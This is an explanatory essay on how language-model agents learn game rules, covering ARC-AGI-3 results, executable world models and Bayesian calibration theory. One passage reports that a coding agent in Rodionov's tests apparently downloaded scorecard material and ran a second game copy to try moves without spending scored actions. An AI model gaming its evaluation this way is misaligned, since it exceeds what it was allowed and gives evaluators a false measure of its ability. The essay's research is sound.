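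Keeping the reasoning and adding compaction raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3% while cutting its output to about a sixth. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) shows the model solving all six levels of cd82, the painting game that Opus 4.7 had failed to complete. Both scores are for the easier public games, so 38.3% does not put GPT-5.6 Sol ahead of Opus 5. ARC Prize defended its standard set-up as fair to all developers, but The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports a dispute over whether the interface ARC Prize had used lacked features already available for Claude.

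These results make the spring failures harder to interpret. Suppose a model rejects a theory at step 40, and by step 90 its context no longer contains the reasoning or the observation behind that decision. The model may well return to the theory, because its weights still reflect the training that suggested it. In a replay, the model can seem to be refusing to give up an inherited belief when it has lost the evidence against it.

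Memory can have a large effect on a model's score. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scores between 17.5% and 62.7% on the Standard harness, depending on reasoning effort, and between 96.7% and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness. With reasoning effort set to "none", its score rises from 35.2% to 96.7%. Astra should have little reasoning to preserve at that setting, so better handling of long histories probably accounts for much of the improvement.

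### Astra's notes and number of actions

On the Standard harness, Astra invented a shorthand for its notes. In one game it wrote "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", meaning that on turn 5 the player was at (24,20), carrying nothing and facing west. Other notes listed what each on-screen control did and where to click it, or a sequence of changes to make. Astra's training must have helped it invent this notation, but the positions and the functions of the controls were specific to the game. The notes let Astra keep a world model in its context after the reasoning that produced it was gone.

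In a Provider Adapter run that scored 98.6%, Astra also used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. That run used maximum reasoning effort, while the 99.9% score came from a lower setting. The median covers only people who completed the level. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to keep needing more exploration than people even after they could solve the games. It now finds that the leading models generally play about as efficiently as people once they understand how a game works.

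ARC Prize points out that the games are deterministic and closed-ended, and do not represent the complexity of the real world. Determinism greatly reduces the interaction needed, because one try shows what a key does in a given state. Some of the games also let the player undo a move. Astra's results are strong evidence that a language model can learn unfamiliar rules from little interaction under these conditions, but much weaker evidence about environments where results vary or mistakes are permanent.

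### Did the models train on similar games?

Memory can't explain the whole rise, because Opus 5 and Astra also did far better than the spring models on the Standard harness. Another possible explanation is training on similar games. Developers have had the format and 25 examples since March, and *ARC-AGI-3* warns that they could generate many lookalikes. ARC Prize believes something like this happened with its earlier benchmarks, whether deliberately or not. During one test, Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly used the benchmark's colour code, in which 3 means green, although the prompt had not mentioned it.

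The evidence about Opus 5 is limited. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes its results on Witness, Guanghan Ning's private benchmark of interactive puzzles. Opus 5 scored 43.4, about the same as Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5, and its lead over Opus 4.8 was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. In a puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move, so it can't have learned them from the results of its actions. In another game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8.

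Ning said one would expect this pattern from training on genre-specific data, but acknowledged that Witness can't show what data Anthropic used. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that a puzzle with familiar mechanics may not test novelty, and that one poor result could be an isolated setback. Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games, though it was far behind overall. Ning later agreed that Opus 5 had improved more broadly, but by much less than its ARC-AGI-3 score suggested.

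Training on similar games probably contributed, although nobody outside the companies can say how much. It could have given a model a better list of possible rules and practice in testing them, but unless a private game had leaked, the model would still have had to discover which rules applied. The more an environment differs from this kind of puzzle, the less such training is likely to help.

### Coin flips and Bayesian updating

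A game replay doesn't show how strong a model's initial belief was or how much evidence should have changed it, but coin-flip experiments do.

The coin-flip study by Gupta and colleagues, which found broadly Bayesian updating, also compared telling models a coin's bias with showing them flips. At least in this simple setting, sequences of flips in the context influenced the models' predictions more than an explicit statement of the bias did, and could also outweigh the models' initial bias. The study used mostly small open models from 2023 and 2024, such as Llama 3.1 8B.

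Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) applied a stricter test in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* A Bayesian's current prediction must equal the average of the predictions it expects to make after the next observation. After three heads in four flips, for example, the Bayesian reference in *BayesBench* gives heads a probability of 4/6. Another head would raise this to 5/7, and a tail would lower it to 4/7. Weighting these by their probabilities gives:

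(4/6 × 5/7) + (2/6 × 4/7) = 4/6

If the average differed from 4/6, an agent would expect, before seeing any new evidence, that its opinion would drift in a particular direction. Falck and colleagues found violations of this condition in models of the GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 generation, and concluded that the models' in-context learning was not Bayesian. The finding is compatible with Gupta and colleagues' results, since a model can move roughly the right distance on average without meeting the exact condition.

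Results also depend on the task. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) had models recommend flights to a simulated user over five rounds, inferring the user's preferences from earlier choices. A Bayesian program became more accurate with each round, but language models, including Gemini 1.5 Pro, typically improved little after the first. Training them to imitate the Bayesian program helped, and the improvement carried over to other kinds of recommendation. Without this training, the models made too little use of new evidence, whereas the larger models in *BayesBench* often became too confident after a few coin flips, so no single correction would fix both problems.

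Forgetting can make an inherited belief especially hard to overturn. Suppose each time an agent sees a new result, the weight of every earlier result falls by a fifth. The combined weight of all its results can then never exceed that of five new ones, no matter how many it sees, because 1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … = 5. The second agent at the locked door, with inherited odds of 999,999 to 1, needed seven openings to change its mind, so it would never change its mind if its evidence faded this way while its prior stayed fixed.

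### When the context contradicts a known fact

Other experiments give a model a specific claim that contradicts what it learned in training. In *ClashEval* (2024), Wu, Wu and Zou asked six models, including GPT-4o, more than 1,200 questions about matters such as drug doses and sports records. They supplied a document with each question and altered the answer in many of the documents. The models adopted the false answer more than 60% of the time on questions they would otherwise have answered correctly. They did so less often when the false answer was further from the truth or when they had been more confident in their own answer.

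Both tendencies roughly follow Bayes' rule, since overturning a confident belief or establishing an extreme claim should take more evidence. Whether the models gave the documents too much weight depends on how much reason they had to trust them. An agent in a new environment should accept a contradiction this readily if it comes from the environment itself.

With pictures, models erred in the opposite direction. In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), Vo, Nguyen and colleagues altered familiar images and asked models to count features in them, such as the stripes in an Adidas logo with four stripes instead of three. Models of the o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro generation averaged about 17% accuracy on these counting tasks, and they tended to give the number that was correct for the original image. Removing the background improved accuracy by 21 percentage points, so the familiar setting had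 partly misled them.

The two studies used different models and tasks, but much of the contrast in their results may arise because a document states its claim in words, while a model has to notice the fourth stripe for itself. ARC-AGI-3 is more like the logo test, because no text states that ls20 isn't Breakout. If this explanation is right, a model's success at following corrections in a prompt is a poor guide to whether it will notice that its environment contradicts its training. Opus 5 and Astra are newer than the models in both studies and may well do better.

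## Can a language model treat what it inherited as hypotheses?

A language model can treat its inherited beliefs as hypotheses if something outside the model decides which ones to keep. In several recent systems, the language model proposes rules for an environment, and ordinary software compares each rule's predictions with what the agent has observed. The model's training still influences which rules it proposes, but a plausible rule that makes wrong predictions fails the comparison.

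But the software can choose only among rules the model has proposed, and it can test them only in situations the agent has been in.

### Writing a program and repairing it

An *executable world model* is a program that an agent can run to predict its next observation. Agents that use one typically work as follows.

1. The language model writes a program that takes the current state and an action and returns the next observation.
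2. Software replays the recorded history. It runs every past action through the program and compares each prediction with what happened.
3. If a prediction is wrong, the language model repairs the program and the software replays the history again.
4. Once the program reproduces the whole history, the agent searches it for a sequence of actions that should reach the goal.
5. The agent carries out the sequence in the environment and stops at the first observation that the program did not predict.
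6. The agent adds the new observations to the history and returns to step 2.

Only step 5 uses any of the interaction budget.

Suppose a block sits in the third cell of a row of five, with a wall at each end, and the agent has a button that moves the block right. The language model's training data included many games in which walls stop things, so its first program contains the rule "the block stops at walls", written as new position = min(old position + 1, 5). The agent presses the button three times.

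| Press | Cell before | Predicted cell | Observed cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 1 |

The third press refutes the rule. The language model repairs the program so that a block in cell 5 moves to cell 1, and the new version reproduces all three presses. The agent can also use it to plan. It now knows that two presses are enough to get the block from cell 4 to cell 1.

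Other repairs fit the same history. "Every third press returns the block to cell 1" also gives 4, 5 and 1. The two rules differ only after three more presses, when the earlier repair puts the block in cell 4 and this one puts it in cell 1. A program could even store the list "4, 5, 1", which reproduces the history but predicts nothing about the fourth press. Such a program passes when it is replayed against the history, so some systems also ask the language model to simplify what it has written. The agent has never moved the block left, so anything the program contains about the left wall is an extrapolation.

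### Coding agents on ARC-AGI-3

In *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, Rodionov (2026) implemented this loop with a coding agent, a language model that can read, edit and run files. For each game, the agent started with nearly empty templates for predicting what an action does, drawing the resulting screen and planning, which it had to fill in as it played. Rodionov prompted it to replay the history after every change and to replace special cases with general rules.

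The agent solved 15 of the 25 public games and scored 58.12% with GPT-5.5, compared with 8 games and 41.29% with GPT-5.4. Results varied a lot between games, and on one game GPT-5.4 scored 100% while GPT-5.5 scored 57.80%. Rodionov suspects that the agent sometimes settled on a wrong model of the game too early and kept refining it, much as Opus 4.7 did in ARC Prize's replays. He suggests having several agents build rival models of the game, and choosing actions that could prove the current model wrong.

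A capable coding agent may also find ways around the interaction budget. In one run of an earlier version of the test, the agent appears to have downloaded a scorecard or similar material from the web. In another, it appears to have started a second copy of the game, where it could try moves without using up scored actions. Rodionov closed these loopholes and excluded the affected results.

The May agent combined several ideas, so its score doesn't show which of them helped. In a July follow-up, *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification to Solve ARC-AGI-3?* (2026), Rodionov compared four versions. The first had to describe the game's rules in words. The second also had to maintain a program, the third also received prompts to simplify it, and the fourth also had to reproduce every recorded screen exactly. All four could write and run code at any time.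 The table gives their average scores on the public games, in percent.

| Model and reasoning effort | Words only | With a program | With simplification | With exact replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |

Having to maintain a program lowered the score in three of the four settings. Prompts to simplify the program helped in every setting except the weakest. The version with exact replay scored highest in every setting, leading the next best version by 0.6 to 6.8 points. That version also received templates and diagnostic programs that the others lacked, so the replay check may not explain its whole lead. Each version played each game only once, so the small differences may be due to chance.

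A better model and more reasoning mattered more than any of these requirements. Together they raised the score of the words-only version from 34% to 73%. With GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, that version completed every public level using 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. The version with exact replay also completed every level, and could at a lower effort setting. Strong models may need less outside checking because they do more checking themselves. But GPT-5.6 Sol came out after the public games, so Rodionov doesn't claim these results would carry over to unseen games.

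These agents saved actions by using a lot of computing time. The median game took nearly four and a half hours, and the longest took 53 hours.

### Noticing that a concept is missing

Replaying the history exposes a wrong rule only if the agent has already done something that the rule predicts wrongly. If the program treats a button as scenery, no plan will involve pressing it, so the agent may never press it and discover the error.

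*OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) counts how often each action has had each effect on each type of object. Suppose clicking a cell has changed it five times and done nothing five times. The system starts every count at 1, so it estimates a probability of 6/12 for each result, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. In a deterministic game, the same action in the same situation can't have two different results, so the description of the situation must be leaving something out.

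Perhaps all five cells that changed were red and the other five were blue. If the system counts results for each colour separately, the usual result in each group has an estimated probability of 6/7, and the uncertainty falls to 0.59 bits. OPINE-World passes the most puzzling groups to the language model, which looks for a distinction like this one. The agent can also use the counts to see which actions it has hardly tried.

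The system keeps notes in ordinary language alongside its program. These can include ideas too vague to program, such as a suspicion that a certain colour matters to a certain object. In tests on one game, the agent needed fewer actions and fewer rounds of repair early on when it could keep these notes.

Courtis and colleagues report that OPINE-World raised Claude Opus 4.8's score on ARC-AGI-3 from 1.5% to 78.4%. The lower score matches ARC Prize's official result, which should come from the semi-private games, while the higher one comes from the easier public games, so the like-for-like improvement is probably smaller. Testing OPINE-World without the counts is a fairer comparison because the games stay the same. The score fell to 58.2%, and the agent completed 12 of the 25 games instead of 20.

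The counts helped most in games where the agent would otherwise have missed something essential. In two games, the version without them kept repeating similar moves and left other interactions untested. Random exploration was not a good substitute. However, the method relies on the games being deterministic, because in a game with randomness, mixed results could be due to chance.

### Rules that hold only some of the time

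*One Life to Learn* (Khan, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) studies an environment in which chance plays a large part. Its system, OneLife, learns without rewards or goals from a single episode of a survival game based on Crafter, a simplified relative of Minecraft. A language model explores with instructions to discover as much as it can about how the game works. It starts with general information about such games, including that they have hostile creatures and tools to craft, but Khan and colleagues do not give it the specific rules.

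After the episode, the system lists what changed at each step. For each change, a language model writes a small program called a law, which has a condition and an effect. In one law, the condition is that the player uses a pickaxe on stone, and the effect is that the player gains a stone. Another law moves zombies towards the player.

Some of these laws will be wrong, and others will be right only some of the time, so OneLife gives each law i a weight θ_i. It predicts that a feature of the next state will have the value v with probability:

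p(v) ∝ φ₁(v)^θ₁ × φ₂(v)^θ₂ × …

Here φ_i(v) is the probability that law i gives to v, and the product includes only the laws that apply. Suppose a single law applies to a zombie and gives it an 80% chance of moving towards the player and a 10% chance of each of two other moves. With a weight of 1, OneLife predicts these same probabilities. With a weight of 0.5, the chance of a move towards the player falls to 59%, and with a weight of 0 the law has no influence and all three moves are equally likely. OneLife chooses the weights that give the observed steps the highest probability, so a law that overstates the chance of a move towards the player gets a lower weight.

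Khan and colleagues tested OneLife by having it pick out the true next state from 7 to 11 candidates, most of which broke the game's rules. OneLife ranked the true state higher than the main baseline did on 16 of 23 game mechanics. The baseline used the same exploration and proposed laws but an older method of setting the laws' weights, so the better ranking must come from how OneLife weights them.

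Even so, OneLife ranked the true state first only 18.7% of the time, compared with 10.8% for the rival and 8.5% for a random model. It was more useful for comparing plans. In three scenarios, it correctly predicted which of two plans would work better, for example that the player should make a sword before fighting zombies. (Guessing would get all three right one time in eight.)

The exploring model did not know the rules, but the game's data labeled its creatures "zombie" and "skeleton". A language model needs little or no observation to suggest that a zombie chases people. Another law lets the player's health recover up to 20 points, the maximum in Minecraft, so that number may well have come from training too. The weights can reduce the influence of such a guess, but only if the episode includes a situation where the guess is wrong.

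*WorldLLM* (Levy, Colas and colleagues, 2025) leaves the rules in ordinary language. One language model predicts what will happen next, using a list of theories in its prompt, and a second proposes changes to the list. The system tends to keep changes that make the recorded events more probable. A separate agent explores and is rewarded for finding events that the current theories predict badly. In a text game about combining objects, this improved the predictions and produced theories that people could read. Like other curiosity-driven agents, the exploring agent can get stuck on random events.

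### Environments the agent can only partly see

An agent that sees only part of its environment has a further difficulty, because it can't directly compare a predicted state with the real one. The system in *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors*, called Pinductor, compares observations instead. (A POMDP is an environment with hidden states.)

In most of its tasks, Pinductor starts with ten recorded episodes, a short description of the task and a list of the kinds of things a state can contain. A language model uses these to write programs that specify how an episode begins, what actions do, what the agent sees and what earns a reward. Pinductor then scores each candidate.

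1. It draws many guesses about the hidden state from the program for how episodes begin.
2. It moves every guess forward using the recorded action.
3. It works out what the agent would see in each case and measures the distance d from what the agent really saw.
4. It gives each guess a weight proportional to exp(−d/κ), where κ sets how much a mismatch matters.

When κ is 1, a guess that matches the observation exactly gets a weight of 1. A guess that is wrong only about which way the agent is facing has a distance of 1, so it gets a weight of 0.37. If these are the only two guesses, the first has a probability of 73%. A program scores well when its surviving guesses keep predicting what the agent sees.

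The language model then revises the best candidates, using a list of their failures and of situations where the candidates disagree. After that, the agent plays three episodes and refines the program further as new data comes in. The table compares the agent's win rate with that of DreamerV3, which practiced for 1,000 episodes.

| Task | First program, no refinement | Pinductor | DreamerV3 from scratch | DreamerV3 with the same recordings |
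|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lava | 8% | 83% | 0% | 39% |
| Four rooms | 5% | 80% | 0% | 91% |
| Unlock | 11% | 53% | 0% | 87% |
| Corners | 14% | 83% | 100% | 97% |

The language model's first program was rarely good enough, so refinement and the three episodes of play contributed a great deal. On Lava, a similar system that could look up the hidden states after each episode won 90% of the time, and Pinductor did about as well.

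But inherited knowledge was essential too. The description of Lava mentions a wall of lava with a gap in it, but not that lava is dangerous. When the team withheld the description, Pinductor's average reward on Lava fell from 0.59 to zero. In a separate test, when the team showed the language model only actions and observations, with no names or rewards, it never identified lava as a hazard. The choice of language model also mattered. With the small model Qwen3 14B, Pinductor won only 10% of Lava episodes.

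### The edge that no demonstration tested

Another task, Block, shows how a correct rule can look like something the agent learned. The agent moves a gripper along three columns of numbered blocks and has to stack them in order. It sees only the column the gripper is at and the block the gripper is holding. The description does not mention that the gripper stays where it is when the agent tries to move it past the end of the row.

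The 780 recorded steps for Block come from a program that already had the shortest solutions, so it never wasted a move pushing the gripper past the end. The recordings therefore don't show whether the edge blocks the gripper or the gripper reappears at the opposite end.

This is why the paper does not credit the data for the eight of ten runs that finished this stage with exactly the right rule. A test of accuracy alone would have counted those runs as successful learners. The other two runs had the same recordings but ended up with the wrong rule. Besides the gap at the edge, the recordings had no examples of five of the task's nine kinds of action.

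The agent won 95% of episodes when it used an exactly correct program and none when it used the wrong wrap-around rule. With that rule, it tried to take a nonexistent shortcut from the first column to the last, so 38% of its actions changed nothing, compared with 6% for agents with a correct program.

Those wasted moves should have been enough to correct the mistake, because no two columns contain the same blocks. If the stack in view is the same after the gripper moves, the gripper can't have reached another column. But the language model can repair the program badly even when it has the evidence. Both runs that began play with the wrong rule kept it for all three episodes. Three runs that began with the right rule switched to the wrong one during play, and only one of them switched back.

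On Lava, by contrast, half of the runs ended with a technically wrong program that did little harm. These programs don't let the agent step into lava at all, whereas in the real game doing so ends the episode. The agent chooses the same route either way, because entering lava never helps. Runs with the wrong program earned 0.46 on average, and runs with a correct one earned 0.51.

### Training on the agent's own interactions

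All these systems leave the language model's weights unchanged. The alternative is to store derived beliefs in the weights by training the model on the results of its actions.

The simplest way to do this is to continue ordinary training on logs of the agent's actions and the observations that followed. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) starts from recordings of experts. At points along these recordings, the agent tries other actions and observes the results. One method trains the model to predict these results. The other has the model use them to explain why the expert's choice was better, then trains it on the explanation. Neither method needs a reward. Across eight environments, they generally outperformed training on expert recordings alone, including on tasks that differed from those in training.

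*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) has the model predict the next state and rewards predictions that are close in meaning to the real one. A prediction that "the drawer is now open" can earn a high reward even if the environment's message is "you open the drawer". An agent trained with both this reward and rewards for completing tasks did better than one trained on task rewards alone, by 6.9 percentage points on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text, and by 5.7 on τ² Bench, which simulates customer service.

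Training of this kind usually takes far more interaction than repairing a program, because one clear counterexample can rule out a programmed rule, while a single training example normally changes a network's predictions only slightly. Training on one game can also change the model's predictions in others. After long practice in a game where objects pass through walls, a model might start to predict that they will do so in a game where walls block them. A program written for one game can't cause this problem, because the agent can stop using it in other games.

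### If the model never proposes the right rule

A system that selects among proposed rules can't select a rule that was never proposed. This problem is more serious when the language model is less likely to propose the right rule. In the Pinductor experiments, 36% of the replies to fifty identical requests for a Block program were exactly right. At that rate, three independent requests have a 74% chance of producing at least one correct program, and ten have a 99% chance. If only one reply in 1,000 is correct, a 90% chance takes about 2,300 requests.

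Mismatches can improve these odds by giving the language model something specific to explain. In the row of five cells, seeing the block jump from cell 5 to cell 1 makes the wrap-around an obvious suggestion. But this doesn't always work. Pinductor also played Minesweeper, where the agent saw only short strings of zeros and ones, and none of the 149 programs that the team checked was exactly right. Without a description, the language model did not even recognise the game, and one of its guesses was a card-matching puzzle. (With a description, Pinductor still won 67% of games on the smallest board, so an imperfect program can be useful.)

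Replaying the history at least exposes some of these failures. If the language model can't find the right rule, its programs keep failing, or they pass only because it has added an exception for each surprise. Rodionov's system prints a warning whenever a program overrides its own drawing rules to match a recorded screen, and treats this as a sign that the agent has misunderstood something. OPINE-World's counts can flag an action with mixed results even when the language model can't explain them. A weighted mixture of laws gives less warning, because it always produces a prediction, even if every law in it is wrong.

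Training the weights avoids this problem because nobody has to state the rule. Each example raises the probability the model assigns to the observed result, even if that probability was very low. With enough examples, a network can learn to predict behaviour that neither it nor its developers could have described.

However, the agent still has to act in a way that reveals the rule. DreamerV3 had no inherited beliefs to mislead it, but when trained from scratch it won no episodes of Lava, Four rooms or Unlock. With the recordings, which included some successful episodes, it won between 39% and 91%. A language model that chooses its own actions may also miss a rule, for a different reason. If a lever works only when pulled twice, and the model's training gives it no reason to try again after the first pull fails, its logs will contain no example of the lever working.

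## When does an agent's confidence match its evidence?

An agent whose logs contain no example of a lever working may be quite sure that the lever is broken. That confidence may follow correctly from the agent's prior and its observations, which is all that calibrated derivation requires. Calibration requires instead that the agent's predictions come true as often as its confidence implies. An agent can meet either standard without meeting the other.

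### The Brier score

Suppose an agent makes t predictions. Let c_s be the probability it gives to some event on occasion s, and let a_s be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. For each forecast c the agent uses, let ā(c) be the fraction of occasions with that forecast on which the event happened. The agent is *calibrated* if ā(c) = c for every such c.

A forecaster who says 30% every day, in a place where it rains on 30% of days, is perfectly calibrated. But the forecasts are no help in deciding when to carry an umbrella. The *Brier score*, which dates from 1950, takes this into account by comparing each forecast with what happened:

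B = (1/t) Σ (c_s − a_s)²

Lower scores are better, and an agent gets its lowest expected score by reporting the probability it really holds. If ā is the overall frequency of the event, the score splits into three parts:

B = K − Res + ā(1 − ā)

The calibration score K is the average of (c_s − ā(c_s))², so it is zero for a calibrated forecaster. The *resolution*, Res, is the average of (ā(c_s) − ā)². It measures how well the forecasts separate occasions when the event is likely from those when it isn't. The last term depends only on the weather. (Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, combine the last two terms into a "refinement score", the average variance among occasions with the same forecast.)

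Over 100 days with 30 days of rain, three forecasters might score as follows.

| Forecasts | Rain on those days | K | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% every day | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 90% on 20 days, 15% on 80 | 90% and 15% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| 100% on the same 20 days, 5% on the other 80 | 90% and 15% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.13 |

The third forecaster exaggerates, and so is not calibrated, but is still much more useful than the first. Exaggeration is also easier to fix. Anyone with the third forecaster's record can read 100% as 90% and 5% as 15%, but no one can use the first forecaster's record to tell which days will be wet.

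### Three successes out of three

Two agents see an action succeed three times in three tries. The first began by treating every success rate as equally likely. The second inherited a Beta(99, 1) prior, which is roughly what an agent would believe after reading that the action worked 99 times out of 100. After r successes in n tries, an agent with a Beta(a, b) prior expects the next try to succeed with probability:

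(a + r)/(a + b + n)

The first agent's uniform prior is Beta(1, 1), so it expects success with probability 4/5, or 0.8. The second expects it with probability 102/103, or about 0.99. Both updated correctly, so both meet the standard of calibrated derivation.

More tries can show which forecast was closer. If the true success rate is 80%, 20 more tries should include about four failures. If it is 99%, the chance of four or more failures is below 1 in 20,000. Success on all 20 tries is about 71 times as probable at a rate of 99% as at 80%.

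Judging the priors requires data from more than one action. Suppose 200 different actions have each worked on their first three tries. If the fourth try succeeds for 160 of them, the agent with the inherited prior was overconfident. If it succeeds for 198, the inherited prior was right for this environment, and the agent with the uniform prior was underconfident despite starting with no opinion.

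### Why a Bayesian expects to be calibrated

In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, Dawid (1982) considered a coherent forecaster, one whose probabilities obey the laws of probability, who learns each outcome before making the next forecast. Dawid proved that this forecaster must be certain of being calibrated in the long run. The certainty extends to any selection of days, such as every day after a wet one, as long as each day is selected using only information available beforehand.

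The proof depends on each forecast being the forecaster's own expectation of the outcome. Under the forecaster's own probabilities, the expected error on each selected day is therefore zero, whatever has happened before. Dawid gives the kth selected error a weight of 1/k and shows that the variance of the weighted sum never exceeds π²/24. The sum therefore converges, which is possible only if the average error shrinks to zero.

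This has an awkward consequence. Suppose that each day a forecaster names a temperature that they think tomorrow's maximum has a 50% chance of exceeding, and over many days the maximum exceeds it 80% of the time. Anyone else would conclude the forecasts are too low, but the forecaster must regard the whole run as bad luck and still put the chance at 50% for the next day.

Dawid thought this counted against coherence as a complete account of rationality. He suggested that people treat their probabilities as a hospital would treat a diagnostic program, using them while they work and revising them when they clearly don't. Such revision is incoherent because the original prior already specified a response to every possible sequence of outcomes. Joseph Kadane made that point in defence of coherence in a comment printed with the article, and added that nobody could write out such a prior in practice.

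Kadane's second point applies to software too, since no working agent has a prior that covers every possible observation. Dawid's theorem still matters for agents close to the Bayesian ideal, because it shows that they can't detect a fault in their whole model from the model's own probabilities. They need to check their forecasts separately against what happened.

### Calibration without knowledge

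Dawid doubted that any coherent prior could be calibrated whatever happened, but left the question open. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, proved that none could. For any prior, he constructed an environment that responds to the forecasts so that none of them matches the event's true probability. If the forecast is 50% or lower, the true probability is 50 percentage points higher. If the forecast is above 50%, the true probability is 100% minus the forecast. Events forecast at 30% then happen 80% of the time, and events forecast at 70% happen 30% of the time. The same construction works against any deterministic forecasting method, since its forecasts define a prior. It resembles Putnam's construction of a sequence that a given predictor never learns.

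*Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) treats forecasting as a game against Nature, which picks the data. Nature can keep any deterministic forecaster miscalibrated, but a forecaster who randomises can make the gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies as small as they like. Suppose Nature plans to make an event happen exactly when the forecast is below 50%. If the forecaster chooses at random between 49% and 51%, Nature can't carry out this plan, because it has to fix the outcome without knowing which number will come up.

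This result makes calibration weaker evidence of expertise. Foster and Hart point out that a forecaster can guarantee calibration with a simple procedure that ignores everything known about the weather. They conclude that the Brier score is the better test of expertise. The guarantee also concerns the long run, and an agent with a budget of 50 actions may run out of actions before it applies.

### When different priors converge

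Agents with different priors often come to agree. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* sets out a general theorem about this, which David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962. Suppose one agent gives positive probability to every event that a second agent considers possible, and both see the same data. The second agent must then be certain that the two agents' predictions about the entire future will converge. If the second agent's probabilities describe the true environment, the first agent's predictions will become correct.

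In QuantEcon's example, two agents start by giving heads probabilities of 11% and 89%, then watch a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. After 600 flips, they disagree about the next flip by only about one percentage point, but their disagreement about the whole future sequence is still 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, down from 0.99 at the start. The theorem doesn't strictly cover this coin, because both agents gave zero probability to a bias of exactly 65%, but a different theorem does. If one agent is certain that the bias is 60% and the other is certain that it is 70%, they will still disagree after any number of flips.

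The two agents who saw three successes will also converge. If the true rate is 80% and 800 of the next 1,000 tries succeed, the first agent will still expect 80% and the second will have come down to 82%. After only 100 tries with the same success rate, the second would still expect about 90%, so agents limited to few interactions may use them up long before their priors stop mattering. The theorem also assumes that the agents see the same data whatever they believe, so it doesn't cover an agent whose dogmatic prior keeps it from ever pressing the button.

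### Belot's objection

Convergence theorems can make Bayesian learning look safer than it is. Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity*, objects that Bayesians must be certain of learning the truth even on problems where failure is the normal outcome. ("Orgulity" means pride.)

When a process has finitely many outcomes, as a coin toss does, an agent will almost surely converge on the true probabilities if its prior gives some weight to every neighbourhood of them. With infinitely many outcomes, typical agents fail to converge for typical hypotheses, yet every agent assigns probability zero to the set of hypotheses on which it would fail.

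One of Belot's examples concerns binary sequences, such as the record of a lamp that is either on or off at each step. An agent watches the lamp and tries to judge whether it will eventually settle into a repeating pattern. The agent is open-minded if further data could always push its probability for "yes" above or below one half. An environment can then repeat a pattern until the agent leans towards "yes", break the pattern until it leans towards "no", and continue like this forever, so that the agent never settles on an answer. Belot shows that failure is typical for open-minded agents, in a precise topological sense, even though each agent assigns probability zero to its own failure.

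Some Bayesians reply by giving up *countable additivity*, the rule that the probability that one of an infinite list of mutually exclusive events occurs is the sum of their separate probabilities. Without it, an agent can coherently doubt that it will converge. Simon Huttegger argues in *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds* (2015) that most of the worry disappears if the theorems are read as claims about a large but finite number of observations. *Deceptive Credences* (2020) examines cases in which an agent approaches certainty in a false hypothesis and can't tell this from approaching certainty in a true one.

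Huttegger's finite reading is the relevant one for an agent with a limited budget, because such an agent will never see an infinite sequence. But a more practical version of Belot's complaint still applies, since the agent's confidence that it will learn the rules comes from the same prior that may be wrong about them.

### When every hypothesis is wrong

Suppose a worn latch lets the door open on 60% of pushes. The agent considers only two rules and starts with even odds between them. Under the push rule, a push works 90% of the time, and under the key rule, a push works 10% of the time. Each opening multiplies the odds for the push rule by 9 and each failure divides them by 9, so after 60 openings in 100 pushes the odds are 9^20 to 1. The agent is now practically certain of the push rule, even though the door opened on 60% of pushes and the rule predicts 90%.

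In general, the posterior settles on the hypothesis nearest to the truth, where the distance from the true distribution P to a hypothesis Q is:

D(P‖Q) = Σ p log₂(p/q)

This is the average number of bits per observation that an agent loses by predicting with Q. For the worn latch, the push rule loses 0.45 bits per push and the key rule loses 1.08. The 0.63-bit difference accumulates with every push, so the agent keeps growing more confident in the push rule, although neither rule gets any closer to the truth.

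If the door has a 50% chance of opening on each push, both rules are equally wrong, and the odds between them change randomly but seldom stay near even. After 100 pushes, a lead of ten openings or ten failures would be ordinary, yet it gives odds of more than 3 billion to 1 for one rule or the other.

Checking the forecasts easily exposes the worn latch. Under the push rule, 100 pushes should produce about 90 openings, with a standard deviation of 3, and the agent saw 60. Other wrong models can pass this check. Suppose each push instead has a 90% chance of giving the same result as the one before. The door then opens about half the time overall, so an agent that treats the pushes as independent will predict about 50% and appear calibrated. But the door opens on 90% of the pushes that follow an opening, so checking only those pushes reveals the mistake. Dawid uses a similar example to show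 why one should test calibration on selected occasions as well as overall.

### Remedies for a wrong set of hypotheses

An agent can partly fix this by considering more hypotheses. If it allows every success rate from 0 to 1, it will learn the worn latch's 60% success rate, but it may still fail to model the sticking latch. A prior that includes every computable rule, like Solomonoff's, is impossible to compute.

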